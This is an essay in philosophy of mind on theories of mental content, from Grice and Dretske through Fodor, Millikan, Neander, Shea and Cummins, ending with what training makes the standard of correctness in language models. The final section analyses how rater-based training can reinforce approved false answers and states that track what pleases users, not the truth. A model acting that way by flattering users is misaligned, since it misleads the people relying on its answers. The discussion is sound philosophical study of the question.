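Spots on a child's face mean measles, and three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. Grice (1957) pointed out in *Meaning* that the word "mean" has a different sense in each case. If the child turns out to have an allergy instead of measles, we have to say that the spots never meant measles. But we can still say that the rings meant that the bus was full, even if the conductor made a mistake and it was half empty.

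Grice called the kind of meaning the spots have *natural* meaning, and smoke has it too. If the smoke in a theatre comes from a machine, it does not mean fire. Someone who smells it and runs for the exit wrongly believes there is a fire, but the smoke itself doesn't misrepresent anything.

Grice explained the bell's meaning through the intentions of the people who use it. Roughly, the conductor means something by the rings if he intends them to affect the driver, and intends the driver's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes, Grice didn't explain the content of the intentions themselves. His account also doesn't explain how the conductor's own belief can be about the bus.

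Philosophers who wanted a purely physical explanation started from natural meaning, because it does not require anyone to have intentions, and looked for something to add to it. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell to show why natural meaning is not enough. If a short circuit rings the bell, the ringing doesn't naturally mean that someone is pressing the button, so it can't be a false sign that someone is.

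### What it takes to carry information

Dretske made the idea of a natural sign exact in 1981, using probabilities. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition. Let r be a signal, s the thing it concerns, and k whatever the receiver already knows about s. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

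The second part ensures that the signal adds something to what the receiver knew. The k is there because one person can learn more than another from the same signal. If you know that a chess knight is on one of two squares, and you learn that it isn't on one of them, you can work out where it is. Someone who doesn't know this learns only that the knight isn't on that square.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal that made it 0.91 likely that an animal is brown and 0.91 likely that it is a dog would carry both pieces of information, but it might not carry the information that the animal is a brown dog, which would have a probability of only 0.83 if the two were independent. Information could also be lost as one signal passed it on to the next, since two steps with a probability of 0.91 each can give a probability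 of 0.83 overall. And if you draw a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red before you look, so it would be odd to say that you already have that information.

Sceptics may reply that no signal ever gives a probability of 1, since the spring in a voltmeter, for example, could always break. Dretske answers that we hold some conditions fixed, such as the strength of the spring, and ask what we can learn from the needle given those conditions. He calls these *channel conditions*, and admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly a practical matter.

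This is why the jammed fuel gauge carried no false information. For Dretske, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

### Ninety-five dogs and five foxes

Suppose that an animal's brain has a state R that we would like to call its representation of dogs. Over a year R switches on 100 times. Dogs cause it 95 times, and foxes that the animal glimpses at dusk cause it 5 times. Then

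P(dog | R) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(dog or fox at dusk | R) = 100/100 = 1

So R carries the information that there is a dog or a fox at dusk, not that there is a dog. If R's content is the information it carries, R was right all 100 times. On this view, the animal correctly registered "dog or fox at dusk" even in the five cases where we wanted to say it mistook a fox for a dog.

The same happens with any other apparent mistake. If a stuffed dog later switches R on, then R's content is "dog, fox at dusk or stuffed dog", and R is still never wrong. If a drug or a blow to the head switches R on, that cause is added to the content too. *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor 1984) made this difficulty famous as the *disjunction problem*, since logicians call a claim of the form "A or B" a disjunction.

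Lowering the threshold to 0.9 lets in "dog", since 0.95 is more than 0.9. But it doesn't keep the disjunction out. No animal is both a dog and a fox, so

P(dog or fox at dusk | R) = P(dog | R) + P(fox at dusk | R)

The last term can't be negative, so the disjunction always scores at least as high as "dog" and passes any threshold that "dog" passes. If "dog" passes, we have two candidates for R's content, and the threshold gives us no reason to prefer either. Yet R's responses to foxes are errors only if R means "dog".

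One could add that R's content is the most specific candidate that passes. Dretske's full theory has a condition of this kind, though with a probability of 1. The condition rules out "dog or fox at dusk", because "dog" is more specific, but it can rule out "dog" in the same way. Suppose that three of the 95 dogs were wearing red coats. "Dog without a red coat" then has a probability of 0.92, which also passes, and is more specific than "dog". R would be wrong about every dog in a red coat, which is no better a result than R being right about the foxes.

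### Asking the question the other way round

So far we have asked how likely a dog is when R is on. We could instead ask how likely R is to come on when there is a dog. To do this we need to know how often the animal met dogs and foxes without R coming on. Suppose there were 1,000 occasions in the year. There was a dog on 100, a fox at dusk on 50, and neither on the other 850, when R stayed off.

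| What R might be about | How often it is there when R is on | How often R is on when it is there | Correlation with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |
| Fox at dusk | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 100% | 67% | 0.79 |

"Dog" now scores higher than the disjunction in the last two columns. Fodor wrote that a state always correlates better with the disjunction than with either half of it. Roche and Sober point out that this is true if "correlation" means the probability in the first column of figures, but not if it means the statistical correlation coefficient in the last column.

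This success depends on the foxes rarely fooling the animal. Suppose it met only five foxes at dusk all year, and R came on for every one. R then comes on for 100 per cent of the foxes but only 95 per cent of the dogs, so the rule "R is about whatever is most likely to switch it on" makes R a representation of foxes at dusk. The correlation coefficient is again higher for the disjunction (0.97) than for dogs alone (0.94). On these measures, R's response to foxes stops counting as an error if they trigger it consistently enough.

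Robert Rupert's "best test" theory uses a rule like this but considers only natural kinds, such as species, which excludes "fox at dusk" and the disjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a small child think of pigs more reliably than a pig does, and that questions may be a natural kind too.

These rules also favour near causes, such as the pattern on the retina, just as mutual information did. Roche and Sober examined eight rules that choose a state's content from probabilities alone, along with 240 combinations of them. They proved that none of these could choose "dog" over both the disjunction and the retinal pattern. They found another rule that can, which squares the probabilities. But there is no obvious reason to square them, and the rule fails if we add that dogs and foxes each make R more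 likely. Roche and Sober still think the search is worth continuing, since many rules are untried.

### Fixing the content during learning

Dretske agreed that beliefs must be able to misrepresent, so he never equated a belief's content with the information it carries. He proposed that a state acquires its content while the animal is learning and keeps it afterwards. Suppose that a teacher shows a child dogs in good light and corrects her until an internal state, R, comes on for dogs and nothing else. During these lessons R carries the information that there is a dog, which becomes its content. If a fox at dusk switches R on a year later, R still has the content "dog", so the child falsely believes that there is a dog.

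According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Fodor's objections is that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and we can't say when the incorrect uses stop being part of learning and start being errors. This objection matters less for a network whose weights stop changing on a known date.

Fodor's more serious objection is that if a fox had wandered past at dusk on the last day of the lessons, it would have switched R on. Dretske can't reply that no fox actually came, because on his account information depends on lawful connections and not on what happens to occur. That is why the thermometer in your room carries no information about the temperature in mine, even when the two rooms are equally warm. So even during the lessons, R carried the information "dog or fox at dusk" and not "dog".

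Dretske could reply that the absence of foxes was a channel condition, like the strength of the voltmeter's spring. If only dogs could have come into the classroom, the probability of a dog given R was 1. But suppose all the dogs in the classroom were spaniels. If we hold fixed which animals were there, then R also carried the more specific information "spaniel", and the child will be wrong when she applies R to a poodle. If we don't hold this fixed, because it was an accident that no poodle came in, then we can't hold the absence of foxes fixed either, since that was also an accident.

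In an actual classroom, we would probably settle what the child's state is about by appealing to the teacher, who was giving lessons about dogs, not spaniels, and would have corrected the child if she had called a fox a dog. But this explains what the child's state is about by what the teacher's intention is about, and we would then need to explain what makes the teacher's intention about dogs.

### Fixing the content in ideal conditions

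Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern debate, appealed to the conditions in which a state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with tree rings. A tree normally grows one ring a year but may grow none in a very bad year, so a stump with eleven rings could come from a tree that lived for twelve years. If the rings mean the age they would match in normal conditions, this stump's rings are wrong by one year, which is a kind of error that doesn't require learning.

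For R, ideal conditions might include daylight, a short distance and nothing in the way. Only dogs cause R in these conditions, so its content is "dog". Foxes cause R only when the light is poor, so those cases are errors.

Fodor asked why the causes that operate in daylight should determine what R means at dusk. R could instead mean "dog" in daylight and "dog or fox" at dusk, and be right both times. To rule this out, we need a reason to treat daylight as the standard for both. Daylight is better for recognising dogs, but darkness is better for seeing stars, and a state that is supposed to distinguish day from night has to work in both. Since we have to know what a state is about to say which conditions are ideal for it, we can't use those conditions to determine what it is about.

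A defender could try to choose the conditions without mentioning what R is about, perhaps by picking those in which only one kind of thing switches R on. Daylight qualifies, because only dogs switch R on then. But late in the evening, when all the dogs are indoors, only foxes switch it on. By this rule, R would be about foxes as much as dogs.

A theory of this kind also makes it impossible for a state to be wrong in ideal conditions. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks some of our experiences may be wrong even then. For example, physical objects may have no colours. If so, your experience of a tomato as red is wrong in the same way every time, even in perfect light.

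The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of her examples, about weight. Suppose people represent a rock as heavy in itself, wherever it is. They might then infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Nothing is heavy in itself, so the state is always wrong, but its content explains why they make this particular mistake. Someone who favours ideal conditions could answer that the people correctly represent the rock as heavy on Earth and go wrong only in drawing the inference. But that makes the inference harder to understand, because "heavy on Earth" gives them no reason to expect anything about the Moon.

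### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does without lessons and ideal conditions and compares the causal connections with one another. He noticed that foxes seem to cause R only because dogs do. If the animal stopped responding to dogs, it would stop responding to dog-like shapes at dusk. But the reverse is not true, because the animal could learn to recognise foxes at dusk and still respond to dogs. The fox connection depends on the dog connection, and the dog connection does not depend on the fox connection, so Fodor called the dependence *asymmetric*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, R means "dog" if:

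- It is a law that dogs cause R.
- Anything else that causes R depends on dogs causing R, but not the other way round.
- The dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had made them salivate earlier. But once they had learned the connection, the bell would still make them salivate, at least at first, even if food no longer did. Without this condition, the theory might imply that salivation means food in the way a thought can.

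The theory also deals with thoughts that are caused by something they are not about, but are not mistakes. Asking someone "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make them think of a dog when no dog is in sight. The question has this effect only because the thought is already connected with dogs, so the thought is about dogs and not about the question.

The main worry is whether the dependence can exist without content. R is a physical event in the brain, perhaps the firing of certain cells, and it isn't obvious why a fox's power to cause it should depend on a dog's. The natural explanation is that the animal mistakes the fox for a dog. But it can only do that if R already means "dog", and the dependence was supposed to explain why R means "dog".

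The physical fact that foxes at dusk look like dogs provides an explanation that avoids the circle. But then it matters how we imagine breaking the connection between dogs and R. Suppose breeders change dogs until they all look like sheep. Dogs no longer switch R on, but foxes at dusk still do, because they look the same as before. In this case, the fox connection does not depend on the dog connection.

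Fodor's defender can say that we should change the animal and leave the dogs as they are. If the animal's brain no longer responds to the dog-like pattern on its retina, then neither dogs nor foxes will switch R on. But this means that the connections from dogs and foxes to R both depend on the connection from the pattern to R, which doesn't depend on dogs, as the example of the breeders shows. So by Fodor's own conditions, R is about the retinal pattern.

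Dogs produce many different patterns on the retina, as well as sounds and smells, and R doesn't depend on any single one. This stops R from being about one pattern, but it may leave R with no content at all. Each sight, sound or smell could still activate R if the others stopped doing so, so there may be no connection on which all the others depend.

Other causes don't seem to depend on dogs. A surgeon with an electrode could make the right cells fire in an animal that had never responded to dogs. Fodor offers his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so a state that fails them could still get its content another way. But if electrodes can produce nearly any brain state, few brain states meet the conditions, and the theory explains little about actual brains.

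### Sorting the causes without using content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the disjunction problem has no generally accepted solution. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains blog, reports that three philosophers connected with Rutgers University told its author that the accepted view there was that nobody had properly solved it. The author disagreed and thought that Dretske, Fodor and others had made important progress, even if problems remained.

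A solution to the disjunction problem has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that produce errors. For R, dogs belong in the first group and foxes at dusk in the second. The question about Fido belongs in neither group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses that question to show that the disjunction problem can arise without any false belief, so a cause that is excluded from the content does not necessarily produce an error.

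The sorting also can't rely on R's content, or on anyone's intentions about R, if the aim is to explain how physical states come to have content at all. This rule is easy to break without noticing, and Landau and Keren raise the same problem for neural networks. Suppose a researcher reports that a unit in a network detects dogs, and that five in every hundred detections are false positives, all of them photographs of foxes at dusk. These count as false positives because she labelled the photographs "dog" and "not dog". With different labels, the same unit would count as detecting dogs and foxes at dusk, with no false positives. To say that the network itself made errors, she needs a standard that doesn't come from her labels, and many philosophers have looked for one in biological function.

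## What sets the standard of correctness: functions, users and targets

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, so a doctor can say something is wrong with it. She is judging it by what hearts are for, not by her own expectations. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories in which functions of this kind set the standard for a state's correctness.

On the usual view, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. Past hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring. Every working heart also thumps, but thumping isn't a function because it didn't help the owners survive. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, because its history hasn't changed. Things can even have functions that they usually fail to perform. Papic (2025), in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*,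 cites the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although hardly any do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) adds two qualifications. First, functions can lapse. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. Second, the standard is purely descriptive, so calling a heart defective doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

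A thermometer has a function too, but only because people wanted to know the temperature, so its function raises the same problem as the teacher's intention to give lessons about dogs. Natural selection creates functions without intentions, so it avoids this problem. Many philosophers think learning can also create functions, within a single lifetime.

### Dretske's bacteria

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If an animal's state R has the function of indicating dogs, R misrepresents when a fox at dusk activates it. The proposal solves the disjunction problem only if R's function is to indicate dogs and not "dogs or foxes at dusk".

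Dretske tested the idea on marine bacteria that die in water with too much oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, towards mud with little oxygen. Southern bacteria have the opposite polarity and swim south, which in their hemisphere is also down. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the northern hemisphere, it still swims south, which takes it up towards the surface, where it dies.

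The bacterium's magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is. But we could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In that case they worked perfectly, and the bacterium died because that direction was no longer a good guide to safety. Selection doesn't favour either description, because the magnets indicated safe water *by* indicating the direction of the field.

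Dretske responded that a creature can misrepresent a distant thing only if it can learn new cues for that thing. Bacteria can't learn new cues, so he gave up the claim that they misrepresent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this condition seems to rule out misrepresentation by innate senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

### Millikan: what the consumer needs

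Millikan looks at how an organism uses a state as well as how it produces it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The first beaver is the producer of the signal and the others are its consumers. In a frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.

The splash means that there is danger at the place and time of the splash. Its content depends on what the consumers' response, diving, is for, which is escaping danger. Diving survived as a response partly because it achieved this on past occasions. For diving to work in the usual way on those occasions, the splash had to correspond to danger there and then.

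Selection can preserve the habit of diving at a splash even if the splash is usually a false alarm. Suppose a predator is present on only one occasion in twenty. Diving every time interrupts nineteen meals and saves a life. If we went by probabilities, the splash would be much better evidence that nothing was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly note that prey animals may often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms them less than missing a real predator.

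Millikan's account also covers signals never used before. A honeybee that has found nectar dances for the other bees, and the direction and length of the run in its dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The rule that connects past dances with places where bees found nectar also gives a new dance its content.

On this theory, the moved bacterium is in error because swimming along the field helped past bacteria only when it led to water with little oxygen. The frog's state represents frog food, so a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food, since catching pellets never fed frogs.

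But past frogs needed more than food. They needed oxygen, a fly that wasn't infected, and no crow standing nearby. We can exclude oxygen because it was there whether or not the state occurred. The other two conditions are harder to exclude. Karen Neander objected that the state would have to represent something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that it could do so only if the frog's eyes received information about infections and crows, which they don't. But if most flies are healthy, a dark speck is evidence of healthy food just as it is evidence of food, so Millikan needs a way to keep "food" while excluding "healthy food".

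Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different worry. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state B that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will run to join a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag among them.

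Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But the kimu that runs to the flag is plainly not trying to avoid predators. A kimu with B acts as it does because of redness, even though the absence of snorf explains why kimu have B.

### Neander: what the sense responds to

Neander's own theory implies that B represents red, which is the conclusion Pietroski wanted about the kimu. Neander holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and that each state represents what the system is supposed to respond to by going into that state.

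The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the visual state represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual error. The state can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

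A pattern of light also causes the frog's state, so Neander needs to explain why the state isn't about light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Her theory covers only sensory states. It couldn't explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow doesn't cause them.

Neander didn't offer the theory as an account of bacteria. If we extend it to them, the moved bacterium correctly represents the direction of the magnetic field, because its magnets respond to the field but not to oxygen.

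### Shea: tasks with a history

Shea starts from the tasks that a system performs, and holds that his approach applies equally to brains and deep neural networks. A system has a task when it produces an outcome robustly and some process has stabilised that outcome. Producing an outcome robustly means producing it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes does this, but a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not. The stabilising process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival, though Shea also lets a designer's purpose play this role.

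A state represents something in the world if it has a suitable relation to that thing, such as correlation, and the relation helps explain how the system performs its task. On Shea's view, as Williams explains it, frogs kept snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually flies, or nutritious objects. The snap therefore fails if the frog catches anything else.

Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. If you line up a map's compass rose the wrong way round and make only half the right turns the map shows, using it will reliably get you lost, but it's still a map. Shea could reply that the map got its content from other people's successful journeys, and that this content explains why misusing the map gets you lost in this particular way. This reply wouldn't help with an internal state that had produced only failures from the start.

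| Theory | What fixes the content | Frog's state represents | Snapping at a pellet | Bacterium moved north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Millikan | What the consumer needed in the past | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | What the sense has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No visual error | No error, if the theory applies |
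| Shea | What explains success at a stabilised task | A fly, or something nutritious | Error | Perhaps represents nothing, since it uses only one kind of cue |

Everyone agrees on what frogs do, so more films of them catching flies won't settle this, but other evidence could help. Biologists could vary the size, speed and food value of the things they show frogs. If some frogs could tell by sight which specks were edible, Neander would have to accept that their states represented this difference. Biologists could also compare ponds where most dark specks are edible with ponds where most aren't, to find out whether food is what keeps the response in the population.

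The remaining disagreement is about what content should explain. Neander appeals to the science of vision, which explains how an animal gets from light to the surface features of objects before anything deeper. The content "food" adds nothing to that explanation, but we need it to explain how frogs get enough to eat. The theories may also be right about different states. A state early in the visual system could represent a small dark moving thing, and the signal that triggers the tongue could represent food.

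### Can functions be definite enough?

The frog illustrates a general difficulty, because selection favours whole chains of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them climb higher, where the grass was richer, so they were better fed and had more young. Every step helped the trait to spread, so we could call any of them its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to specks, which led the frog to catch them, get food and have offspring.

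Millikan and Neander each use a principle to pick one link in this chain, but they pick different links. Nicholas Agar includes several links, so the state represents "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value occur together. Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indefinite and compares this to vagueness. The word "bald" is useful even though we can't say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have.

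Bergman's position seems reasonable for frogs. If a frog snaps at a damaged fly that contains no food, there may be no fact about whether its state is right. But if it snaps at its own leg, the state is wrong on every proposal above. We can therefore still classify many cases as errors under an indefinite standard. The indefiniteness becomes a problem when the candidate standards differ on the case that interests us.

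### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the particles happen to form an exact copy of him. This Swampman talks and acts like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But he has no history of selection or learning, so most of the theories above imply that he has no beliefs, and that when he says he is looking for his house, he isn't thinking about any house. Many people find this impossible to accept.

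Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. If water is H₂O, there couldn't be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Likewise, if beliefs are states with a certain history, a Swampman with beliefs only seems possible. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman doesn't count against it. Critics doubt that a theory can explain what beliefs are while allowing that beliefs of a completely different kind are possible.

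Consciousness makes the case harder. If a person's experiences depend only on the current state of their body, Swampman sees red when he looks at a tomato. It then seems to him that something is red, which appears to be a state with content. Defenders have to deny either that experience depends only on the body or that having experiences requires having states with content.

Others change the theory. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, whatever the trait's history, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Shea still requires a history but allows it to be short. As Landau and Keren describe his view, Swampman begins without settled contents and acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success.

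A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights would raise the same problem. Ordinary copies don't, because they are made from the original and so can share its history. If history sets the standard of correctness, a researcher can't work out from the weights alone when the network's states are wrong, and she also needs to know how it was trained.

### States that are useful but never right

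A beaver's splash can be wrong nineteen times in twenty, because the one time it is right is enough to keep the response going. Mendelovici's objection concerns states that are wrong every time but still useful. Suppose that everyone sees a nine-metre drop as ten metres deep and overestimates every other drop in the same way. This would keep people away from cliffs, so selection might well favour it. But whenever the state for "ten metres" saved someone, the drop was nine metres deep. A teleosemantic theory therefore seems to imply that the state represents nine metres and is always correct.

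Papic sets out the dispute that followed between Mendelovici and Marc Artiga. Mendelovici applied her argument to colour:

1. If teleosemantics is true, any property that we reliably represent must have existed at some time.
2. We reliably represent colours.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, colours must have existed at some time.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether objects really have colours, and Mendelovici thinks we shouldn't be able to settle the question this easily.

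Artiga accepts the first step but denies that we know the second just by examining our own experience. On his view, we learn what our states represent by finding out what selection favoured them for, and we might discover that the states we call experiences of colour represent something else. Mendelovici answers that we need some idea of what our thoughts are about before we have a theory. Otherwise, we would have no reason to object to a theory on which the thought we call "dog" means "dog or fox at dusk".

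Mendelovici seems right that we can't set aside everything we believe about our own thoughts, but this doesn't have to mean trusting introspection. If people who see a nine-metre drop as ten metres deep also cut their ropes a metre too long, that further use of the state is evidence that its content is "ten metres". A defender of teleosemantics could then say that the state has several consumers, and that its content has to explain how all of them succeed and fail. If a state inside a network had only one use, there would be no such evidence, and it would be hard to justify calling the state wrong by a tenth rather than right on a different scale.

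### Cummins: content and target

The accounts so far use the same facts about function to explain both what a state represents and when it is wrong. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins separated the two. The *target* of a representation is what a system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the representation's content and its target.

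If you use an accurate map of Hull to find your way round Leeds, you will get lost, because the target is now Leeds. The map's content hasn't changed, only its use. In a chess program, one memory slot may be for the current position on the board. An arrangement of pieces stored there is right if it matches the board and wrong if it doesn't, but it is the same arrangement either way.

Cummins thought that theories that explain content by use could not properly account for error, because to say that someone has misused a representation, we need to know what it represents apart from this use. Papic recounts Cummins's related objection to theories based on detection. To detect cats reliably, you have to know what they look like, for example that they have fur, whiskers and four legs. This requires you to have representations of cats already, so detecting cats can't explain how you first got those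 representations. Robert Rupert replied that the knowledge might be implicit, or even innate. Papic answers that we would then have to explain how the innate states got their content.

Cummins needs separate accounts of content and targets. For content, he relied on structural correspondence, so a map of Hull may also fit some other town. For targets, he relied on the function of the mechanism that uses the representation, so any indefiniteness in the function carries over to the target. Still, with this distinction, the content of the frog's state could be that something small, dark and moving is in a certain place, while the tongue mechanism uses the state to represent where food is. When a pellet goes by, the content fits the pellet but not the target.

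### What training makes the standard

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. During training, an algorithm changes a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. Unlike evolution, which preserves some organisms and not others, training repeatedly changes a single network. This difference matters less if we count learning from feedback as a source of functions, as Shea does.

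Language models first train on text. Suppose that in the training data, people answer the question "Are bats blind?" with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time and "No" the other 30 per cent. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, its average loss in bits on this question is

L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when q, the probability the model gives to "Yes", is 0.7. Bats can see, so "Yes" is the wrong answer to whether they are blind. But a model that gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 2.37 bits, and training would push it back towards the popular mistake.

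Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings. Suppose that the finished model has a direction in its activations along which a high score leads it to answer "Yes", and that the score is high when someone asks about bats. Whether this activation is correct depends on what we take its function to be:

| What the state has the function of tracking | What the high score then represents | Correct if raters believe the myth? | Correct if raters look it up? |
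|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bats are blind | No | No |
| Plausible text | Text like this usually continues with "Yes" | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | Raters will prefer "Yes" | Yes | No |

The numbers in the activation are the same in every row. A probe that reads the score perfectly can't tell us which row applies.

For a model trained only on text, plausible text is the best candidate for the standard of correctness for its outputs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) supports this with a thought experiment. If we trained a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, it would probably still learn to predict the next word well. So prediction alone doesn't seem to give a model any function that involves the world. But this doesn't show that a model trained on English never tracks the world as a means of prediction. A frog raised on moving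 dots might snap just as well as a wild one, yet the wild frog's state could still be about flies. An internal state may have a different function from the model as a whole, as Williams argued about maps of real capitals.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from the *ultimate* functions it serves by doing so. In these terms, they argue that the ratings used in fine-tuning can add the ultimate function of producing true statements. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly holds that after such training a model's internal states also aim at the reward, which includes truthfulness. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that this later training isn't what makes language models so capable, since they produce apparently meaningful text without it. This seems a good objection to using ratings to explain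 why a model's words have meaning at all, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that ratings change what counts as a mistake.

The harder choice is between truth and approval. Suppose that raters judge 100 answers:

| | Raters approve | Raters disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 10 |
| False | 15 | 5 |

Truth and approval coincide for 75 answers. For the other 25, training follows approval, reinforcing 15 false answers and discouraging 10 true ones. Neander would ask whether training favoured approval as a means to truth or truth as a means to approval. The developers may have wanted the first, but the algorithm rewards approved answers whether or not they are true.

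This need not mean that the model's states track approval, because approval could play the same role in training that offspring play in evolution. Natural selection favors frogs that leave more offspring, and eating helps only if it contributes to that. A frog that eats well but is eaten by a heron before it breeds leaves no more young than one that starves. We still take the frog's state to represent food rather than future offspring, because food is what the state had to match in order to help frogs reproduce. For the model, we would likewise have to ask what its state had to match in order to earn approval.

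The standard of correctness for a model's internal states probably varies with the subject. If raters check answers about capital cities in an atlas, states that match the real capitals earn approval, so training preserves them because they are true. If raters score replies about users' poems by whether they are encouraging, training may preserve states that match what users hope to hear. One model could therefore have some states whose function is to track the truth and others that function to track what pleases people. For some states, there may be no definite answer as to which function they have.

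Engineers can investigate this in a way biologists can't, because they can repeat the history. They could train two copies of the same model, one with raters who look up facts about bats and one with raters who believe the myth. If the high score disappears only in the first copy, the raters' checking made the difference. The result would still need interpretation, since the two groups of raters would also have approved different answers, but it would show whether the facts about bats influenced which states survived.

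Cummins's distinction also raises a question about use that training doesn't settle. Suppose that someone asks the model to write a story about a farmer who believes that bats are blind, and the same high score leads the farmer to say so. If the score means that bats are blind, it is wrong when the model uses it to represent bats but right when the model uses it to represent what the farmer believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind without changing any weights, and here that standard depends on a fictional farmer's beliefs.

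## Whether the state can be about something that does not exist

The farmer who believes that bats are blind never lived, but a model that writes his story has to keep track of what he believes. The fourth mark of intentionality is that a state can concern something that does not exist. This is easy to confuse with ordinary error, so it helps to compare three cases:

- The float in a fuel gauge jams, and the needle stands at half when the tank is nearly empty.
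- Steam from a shower sets off a smoke alarm.
- The Spanish explorer Juan Ponce de León, according to a legend that historians doubt, sailed to Florida to find the Fountain of Youth.

The gauge gives a false report about a real tank. Similarly, when the alarm goes off and there is no fire, we can treat it as falsely reporting that something in the house is burning. The report is then about the house, which exists, so we needn't say that it is about a non-existent fire.

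Ponce de León may have had a false belief about Florida, but that doesn't fully explain how he could think about the Fountain of Youth. He also wished to find it, and a wish is neither true nor false. Someone who says that there is no Fountain of Youth is thinking about it too, and what they say is true.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes from three claims, each of which seems true:

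1. Thinking of something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
2. A relation can hold only between things that exist.
3. People think of things that do not exist.

Ponce de León thought of the Fountain of Youth, which never existed. This is a problem if thinking is a relation and relations hold only between things that exist, because then everything anyone thinks of exists. "Exist" here has to include having existed in the past, because a man alive today can be taller than Napoleon.

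### Denying that thinking is a relation

Brentano came to doubt the first claim. In a 1911 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he pointed out that if one thing is larger than another, both exist, as do a cause and its effect. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. If the thinker correctly denies that the thing exists, it can't exist. He concluded that thinking resembles a relation in some respect and might be better called "quasi-relational".

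Brentano's label describes what thinking is not, but it doesn't explain how a thought of Zeus differs from a thought of Pegasus, since each has a thinker and no existing object.

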